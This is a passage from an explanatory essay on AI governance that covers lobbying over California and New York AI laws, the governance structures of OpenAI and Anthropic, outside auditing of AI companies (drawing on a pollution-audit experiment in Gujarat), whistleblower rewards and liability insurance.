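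Nvidia's influence delayed tougher controls for about a year, and it took a spy scandal and a change of power in Congress to overcome it. But the bills would mostly restrain China and the companies that supply it. American AI companies might gain from them, because they would have more chips to buy and weaker Chinese competitors. A Congress willing to pass these bills might still refuse to slow down OpenAI or Anthropic.

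### Disclosure laws in California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did some academics who feared it would harm open research. Wiener, the bill's author, had already dropped a planned new regulator and most penalties for violations that hadn't yet caused harm, partly because Anthropic asked him to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

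Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill that September.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology investors and trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

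| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

California passed its law even though it had more to lose than any other state. Most of the leading companies are based there, and the state taxes gains on shares as ordinary income. But the rules that passed cost companies little. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes. Neither state kept the measures that could have stopped a company from releasing a profitable model. The evidence therefore supports Amodei's claim less well than a weaker one, that the industry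 can keep out rules that would cost it a lot of money.

Even this weaker claim needs caution, because not everyone who wanted the laws narrowed was trying to protect profits. Amodei favours starting with disclosure and adding stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appears. Jack Clark, his co-founder, complained in June 2025 that the RAISE Act was too broad and that its fines could hurt small companies. Legislators who were unsure how dangerous AI was might have passed much the same laws without any lobbying.

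### The government's own stake

A government can have reasons to protect the AI industry even without being lobbied. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That overstates how much growth depended on AI, because the category includes other technology and many of the machines were imported. But few presidents would want to risk losing even half of that growth before an election.

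Share prices add to the pressure. Infobae puts Nvidia's value at about $6 trillion, so a rule that cut its share price by 10 per cent would cost its owners, including pension savers, about $600 billion. That loss would be visible at once, unlike any accident the rule prevented.

The federal government also has a more direct financial interest, because its 25 per cent share of H200 sales earns it more when Nvidia sells more to China. Kommersant's *FT*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times* and others, mentions talks within the administration about taking stakes in leading AI companies. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, has pointed out that Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards a new White House ballroom came months before the H200 approval. The timing doesn't show that the gift led to the approval.

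Despite these interests, the government had Anthropic restrict access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 because of cybersecurity fears. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. It later lifted the limits on Anthropic, but while in force they were a stronger restraint than anything in SB 53. An administration that opposed most AI regulation was willing to hold back a valuable American product when it saw a specific threat.

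### Staying ahead of China

The administration says it regulates AI lightly because of rivalry with China. According to Hindustan Times, US officials fear that if China had the more powerful AI, it could become the world's main supplier and gain political and military strength. On this view, a rule that slows American companies weakens the country, so the government would oppose it even if AI companies made no money.

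Both sides of the chip dispute appeal to this rivalry. Sacks endorsed the argument that the AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for Trump to position the United States favourably against China. Huang argues that if Nvidia can't sell in China, the Chinese company Huawei will have a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, replied that the issue was "the future of military warfare". People who agree that the United States must win can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a rule, which makes it easier for money to influence the decision.

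National rivalry was less persuasive as a campaign message. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" did not resonate at all in places where the party needed it to.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some opponents of AI rules think warnings about AI serve a commercial purpose. When the heads of four AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump said "negative forces" were behind the talk of guardrails and were raising "things that won't happen". Other critics have called Amodei's predictions of job losses marketing stunts, because a product that could do half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would appeal to buyers.

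If the warnings are marketing, they have had expensive side effects. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked products whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Limits on data centres would raise these companies' costs. The backlash doesn't prove that the warnings are sincere, because a clumsy marketing campaign could also have provoked it.

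Sacks made a different accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. If complying with a law cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a tenth of that revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend about 0.003 per cent of its own.

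SB 53 and the final RAISE Act largely avoid this problem, because their main duties don't apply to smaller developers. But a company can also gain from rules that burden its large rivals. Anthropic already published long safety reports, so a law that made everyone publish them added little to its work. The chip controls it supports would weaken the Chinese companies whose free models compete with its own. Anthropic may be sincere, but its support for these rules is poor evidence of that. Support for a rule that would burden Anthropic more than its competitors would be much better evidence.

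### Telling profit from rivalry

Profit and national rivalry often lead to the same policy, so they are easiest to tell apart as motives when they would lead to different ones, as with disclosure laws. Publishing a safety plan hardly slows a company down, so fear of China is a weak reason to oppose California's disclosure law, SB 53. Opponents also argued that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state, but that objection is mostly about cost.

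The cryptocurrency industry has no arms race with China comparable to AI's, yet its main super PAC spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, and Leading the Future followed its methods. The hope of profit alone is evidently enough to make an industry fight rules in this way.

The H200 decision is harder to interpret because the administration probably wanted both money and to keep China dependent on American chips. It asked for a quarter of the revenue, which it would not have needed if dependence were its only aim. But it did not let Nvidia sell China its best chips, as it would have if it cared only about money, and Trump has repeatedly said he wants to keep those out of China. Records of what officials discussed before the approval could show how much each motive mattered, and Democrats will be able to demand them when they take over the committees in January.

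If China agreed to a limit on AI development that the United States could verify, American companies could no longer cite China as a reason to fight the same limit at home. Their response would be the clearest test of whether they oppose limits because of profit or rivalry. Without such an agreement, the two motives can't be fully separated for the most capable models, because the same model can earn billions and help an army, and the profits from one generation pay for the data centres that train the next. Someone who makes money from selling these models may also come to believe sincerely that the country's safety depends on building them quickly.

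## Company structures meant to resist the pull of profit

A company that expects commercial pressure can bind itself in advance by giving someone other than its investors the power to block its decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this. Neither arrangement lowers the cost of a delay, so at most it can change who decides whether to accept that cost.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a company, controlled by the charity's board, that could take investment. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and its directors had no duty to earn them a profit.

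A cap changes an investor's behaviour only when the investor expects to reach it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investor can receive at most 100. A careful plan pays 80 for certain, while a hasty one would pay 300 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. The cap lowers the hasty plan's average payout from 270 to 90, which is still more than 80. The investor would prefer the careful plan only if it paid more than 90. A cap of 100 times the investment is so high that most investors could ignore it for years.

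The limit was also easy to loosen. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would reach about 620 times within a decade. A cap also leaves the total prize the same size, because profits above it go to the charity, whose directors may then want enormous profits for the good they could do with them.

### Five days in November 2023

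On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

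Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* says the pressure on OpenAI's board came from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who owned valuable equity. The staff had a share sale coming up that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and many of them would have lost a lot of money if the sale collapsed. Money was probably not their only motive, because many liked Altman and the board had barely explained its decision. Altman held no shares. The board could dismiss anyone, but it couldn't make the researchers stay, and without them it would have controlled very little.

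The board may not have been trying to put safety ahead of profit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. If the review is right, the episode is a poor test of whether a board would stop a dangerous product, though it still shows how much power employees with shares can have.

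Critics usually worry that such boards will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, add that a board answering to nobody may do too much, harming both investors and its own cause. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. Similarly, at OpenAI, Altman came back and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

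Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are too few to give a failure rate. A boycott over a territorial conflict also has little in common with an unsafe AI model. But the cases suggest that a board needs support from its staff as well as from the law. Directors would have a better chance of winning that support if they could show employees a bad test result than if they could only say they had lost confidence in someone.

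### What replaced the cap

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the control of its parent charity. It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 it made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It also abolished the cap on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

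Whether that was a good trade for the charity depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26 per cent stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $30 trillion, the value that Amodei imagines, the charity would have received $29 trillion under the caps, but would get $7.8 trillion from the stake. The charity would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion. So the charity gave up most of its claim to the very large payouts that the cap was meant for, and investors regained a share of them that could be worth trillions.

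OpenAI's foundation kept more control over the company than its financial stake alone would give it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two. The attorneys general of California and Delaware still supervise the foundation, and OpenAI has to notify Delaware before making significant changes to its governance.

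In practice, many of the same people sit on the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

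The chief executive or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are little evidence of whether the committee would do so, because there is no public sign that Altman opposed them. A stock market listing may be a harder test. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

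### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Gadinis (2026), a Delaware court held in July that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on stockholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that wealth against other people's interests.

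That protects directors who choose to be careful but hardly compels them to be. Delaware law accepts almost any balance that informed, disinterested directors could reasonably strike. In a listed company, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over the balance. People whom an AI system might harm have no such right. Anthropic therefore relies on who chooses the directors, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share that determine this.

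| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing a majority of directors | No |
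| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. The trustees choose four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four founders can control its vote.

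This structure protects Anthropic well against outside shareholders. Even if every other investor wanted to replace Amodei with someone who would release models faster, they couldn't outvote the founders, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Whether the structure protects anyone against the founders depends largely on how independent the trust is.

### Who can overrule the trust

Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the trustees' four board seats carries extra approval requirements. According to Fried, in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule that appointment. This leaves three seats that the trustees can be sure of filling by themselves, the same number as the founders. Fried says the changes made before the listing "watered down" the trust, though he doesn't think they fundamentally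 altered how the company is run.

Some people have always been able to override Anthropic's trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the trust's designers, describes a safeguard that let a large majority of stockholders override them, with the required majority growing as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", and say it made Anthropic safer for investors but weakened its trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

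By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees agree. This takes the decision away from fund managers and suppliers such as Amazon and gives it to people who know far more about the models. But most of them also have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares, and OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023. If the trust tried to stop a product that founders and staff both wanted to sell, they could overrule it and would stand to gain from doing so.

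Outsiders could do little to defend the trust in such a dispute. According to Sharma, shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep them until the case ends. A stake of that size would cost about $100 billion at the offer price. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but if they all let the trust become a formality, only a very large investor could challenge this in court.

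The trustees' independence also matters. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on their independence. He calls the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees with no shares have no financial reason to approve a product without proper scrutiny. But the hired agents in Moore's experiments were biased even when paid a flat fee, and a trustee who relies on Anthropic's managers for information might become biased in a similar way.

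### Who decides on a release

The trust doesn't decide whether Anthropic releases a model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can dismiss the chief executive only by choosing directors who will do so. Under the company's scaling policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final judgement on whether the company's risk assessments and release plans are adequate. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires them to defer to the board.

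An important exception applies when Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rivals' models already create much of the same danger. According to Sharma, both the board and the trust must then approve the report that makes this argument. A company in a race is likely to use this excuse, so a veto is sensible here. But managers write the report, and they could avoid the veto by arguing that the model is safe enough in its own right.

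Sharma suggests that every AI company's finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. If that cost would cause a crisis, the board has little real power to say no. Anthropic could currently afford such a delay, given the cash it raised. Sharma also wants companies to record, before a release goes ahead, who overrode a safeguard and why. That would make it harder for managers to invent a good reason later.

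### Giving away most of the money

The founders would personally lose less from a delay if they keep their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including some options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A delay that reduced the price by a tenth would cost him about $2 billion on paper. If he keeps his pledge, about $400 million of that loss would be his, and the rest would fall on the causes he supports.

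Someone who wants the money for houses and yachts should therefore care only 20% as much about the share price after making the pledge, but someone who wants it for charity may care as much as before. The donor may even be more willing to gamble, because a charity that saves lives can often do nearly as much good with its fifth billion as with its first, while a fifth billion adds little to a rich person's comfort. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used this reasoning to defend taking very large risks with money he said he would give away.

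There is a little evidence that people respond less to the size of a reward when it goes to charity. In 2014 the economist Alex Imas published an experiment in which people did a tiring task either for their own pay or for a charity they had chosen. At low rates they worked harder for the charity. When he raised the rates, people working for themselves put in more effort, but those working for charity did not. If founders respond the same way, a pledge to give away their wealth would leave them wanting the company to succeed but make them care less whether it is worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion. The sums in the experiment were small, though, and no study has followed billionaires before and after a pledge.

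A founder's pledge to give away shares is only a promise until the founder transfers them, and its effect on the founder's judgement depends on how firmly they mean to keep it. Anthropic's structure makes the promise easier to keep because, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes come with his shares, so he would eventually lose control if he gave the shares away.

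And the pledge does nothing to weaken a founder's wish to win the race, or to be proved right about how to build AI.

### Companies owned by foundations

Companies with a structure like OpenAI's present one are more common in Denmark than in the United States. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 per cent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77 per cent of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation, which supports scientific research, owns about 30 per cent of the brewer Carlsberg and has around three-quarters of the votes. The economist Steen Thomsen has studied such companies for three decades.

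In 2004 Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies under foundation control performed at least as well financially as others. A 2018 study by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Thomsen's research also suggests that such companies are at least three times as likely as others to survive for 40 years. This could be partly because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already doing well.

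These results are evidence that a company without profit-seeking owners need not waste money, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a foundation will give up profit to protect strangers. Fried and Reiter argue that at Novo Nordisk, and at the chocolate maker Hershey, which a trust controls, the mission and the investors' interests mostly align. Novo Nordisk's foundation, for example, pays for research out of dividends, so it wants the company to sell more insulin.

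Two episodes suggest that foundations can respond to commercial pressure much as other owners do. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of Carlsberg's capital, which helped the company pay for a large takeover. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, seven directors said they would leave because they disagreed with its controlling foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chairman, who wanted faster change, became the company's chairman, and foundation control sped up the response to a rival.

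A study by Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) is more encouraging for OpenAI. It covered more than a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations and found that those whose foundations kept some distance from management did better financially. One measure of distance was whether the foundation and the company had different people on their boards. The study was about profits, but a foundation that shares most of its directors with its company would probably also find it harder to refuse a launch those directors had already approved.

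### Do benefit corporations behave differently?

The evidence on public benefit corporations is thinner. Most are small and private, and companies that choose the form may have been more public-spirited to begin with, so a simple comparison with ordinary companies can't isolate the effect of the law.

Studies of what benefit corporations promise and publish give little reason for confidence in them. In 2015 the legal scholar Haskell Murray looked for the public benefit reports that many states require of these companies and found that fewer than one in ten complied. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021) read the charters of the few that were publicly traded and found that most stated their purposes so vaguely that a court would struggle to tell whether a company had failed to pursue them.

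Investors don't seem to mind the public benefit corporation form, perhaps because they expect it to change little. When the software company Veeva Systems asked its shareholders to let it become one in 2021, about 99 per cent of the votes were in favour. Few shareholders would have voted for it if they had expected it to cost them much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The price has since shown little sign of a large discount.

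Veeva was the most valuable listed public benefit corporation before Anthropic, which was worth about 30 times as much when it went public. The record of smaller companies does not show how well the public benefit structure resists the pull of profit when a single delay could cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What a stock market listing changes

The argument that a listing weakens these protections rests partly on how managers of listed companies behave. In a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 78 per cent of about 400 American finance executives said they would sacrifice some of their company's value to report smoother earnings. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified for its social and environmental standards when it listed in 2015. Two years later, after an investor demanded higher profits, the board replaced the chief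 executive and cut jobs, and Etsy then let the certification lapse.

What happened at Etsy couldn't happen to Anthropic in the same way, because Etsy's founders had no special votes. But shareholders who can't vote out the founders can still sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips and easier for rivals to hire employees paid in shares. DT Next expects Anthropic to ask investors for patience during its first two years on the market, while it spends hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, its founders will think about the share price even if nobody can dismiss them.

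A listing may also change who works at the company. The economist Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American technology companies that listed with others that filed to list and then withdrew. The quality of a company's own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 per cent after a listing, partly because skilled inventors left. Anthropic's safety researchers could now afford to leave too, and those most worried about the company's direction may be the first to go. Those who stay can speak more freely if they no longer need the salary.

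Supporters of founder control reply that someone will always have to make the final decision, and that the founders have thought about these dangers for longer than any fund manager. Gadinis quotes their letter in the prospectus, which says the company held back its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". An ordinary board might have faced a lawsuit or a revolt for that. On this view, the Class F share lets the founders make such a choice again when far more money is at stake. Because they own only about a tenth of the company, they would also bear only about a tenth of the cost to shareholders.

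But founder control preserves whatever the founders want, which may not be caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue. Meta's outside investors were asking for more care, and a founder with extra votes could ignore them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* doubts that having seven founders instead of one will help much. The seven have worked together for years, share a belief in their own special role, and have fortunes that depend on the company's growth. Such a group is prone to the shared denial that Bénabou describes.

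The founders' control will end once most of them have left, because their special share will then disappear. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for outsiders to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees would then have to judge for themselves whether the managers were underestimating a danger, which would require enough technical knowledge.

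## Outside checks and ways of sharing the gains

Trustees who can't judge a danger themselves need someone else to do it, and most proposals give that job to outside auditors. The auditors' findings should correct for the effect of expected profit on a company's own judgement. Auditors can also ease the pressure from rivalry, because companies are more likely to slow down together if each has proof that the others are keeping their word. But a company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too much fault may lose the client.

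### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

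The researchers chose 233 of 473 plants at random and put them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

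Under the old rules, auditors routinely reported false readings. They said only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant obeying the law. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 per cent, and reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations.

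About six months after the last audits, actual emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that the rules changed the firms' behavior. But every plant in the first group got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without the repeat visits, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

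AI auditors would find it harder to check one another's work than engineers measuring the same chimney, because experts may disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims. A bonus for accuracy would therefore work only for tests with a clear answer. Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

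### Who audits the AI companies

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during training. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The companies then had to settle what these evaluators could publish. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

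On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object in public. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Another evaluator, the biosecurity group SecureBio, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

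Anthropic also hired Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it will pay Faculty directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, so it could easily afford to pay into a central fund instead.

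METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* still questions METR's independence because one of its funders is Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that organisation, has since joined Anthropic's staff, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. A central fund with many contributors would help with this problem too.

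A separate METR report shows both the value and the limits of outside access. In November, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check his claim.

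Lawmakers have proposed several other systems. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have outside audits but lets them hire the auditor. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could look for the most lenient certifier, as plants did in Gujarat. California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and limit their ties to clients, but clients would still choose and pay them.

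The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement specifies no common auditor or testing method.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
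|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The regulator and the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | The public, with redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with limited rights to publish |
| SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The public, in edited form at most |
| SB 813 | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | The certifier, which reports to the state |
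| AB 1405 | The client | The client | The client |
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

None of the arrangements for AI would assign auditors at random or have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. Anthropic's proposal for a future federal law is closer to the Gujarat rules. The Decoder reports that it includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent "evaluator shopping". Gujarat had more than thirty audit firms to draw on, and there may be too few qualified AI evaluators for random assignment to make much difference at first. But a regulator could already ask a second group to repeat a random sample of tests.

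Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, partly because the two gave different weight to the local economy. An independent evaluator can therefore still go easy on a company if the evaluator's employer wants the industry to grow.

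### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem that managers keep from the board and the auditors. Whistleblower laws are meant to make it safer or more profitable for employees to report it. Like audits, these laws affect leaders' judgement, because a leader who expects a warning to come out anyway has less to gain by ignoring it.

In 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales published a study of who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of cases in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A US law lets people who report fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers, and the government is a major buyer of health care. This may help explain the gap, though other differences between industries could also contribute. Protection from retaliation seems weak on its own, because 82 per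 cent of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An employee who shows that an AI company misled investors about a danger could qualify. But few AI safety problems break securities law, and the fines in AI laws are small. California's AI law protects employees who blow the whistle but doesn't reward them. If it paid them 30 per cent of the maximum fine for a first violation, which is $1 million, they would receive $300,000. Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement.

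Protection also has to cover conversations with auditors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff may now hesitate to speak to these assessors. A law could list what employees may tell an approved evaluator, so they wouldn't have to guess.

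### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company count harm to strangers as its own cost. If it applies to every company, it also reduces the advantage a careless rival would have. Governments can partly solve the "judgment-proof" problem, in which a company causes more harm than its assets can pay for, by requiring companies to buy insurance.

In the earlier worked example, hurrying is worth 9.0 to the firm, waiting is worth 7.6, and each accident costs strangers 40. The chance of an accident is 10 per cent if the firm hurries and 5 per cent if it waits. An insurer that covers the harm and can see how careful the firm is would charge about 4 for hurrying and 2 for waiting. Hurrying is then worth 5.0 and waiting 5.6, so the firm waits. If the insurer can't tell the difference and charges 3 either way, the firm still hurries.

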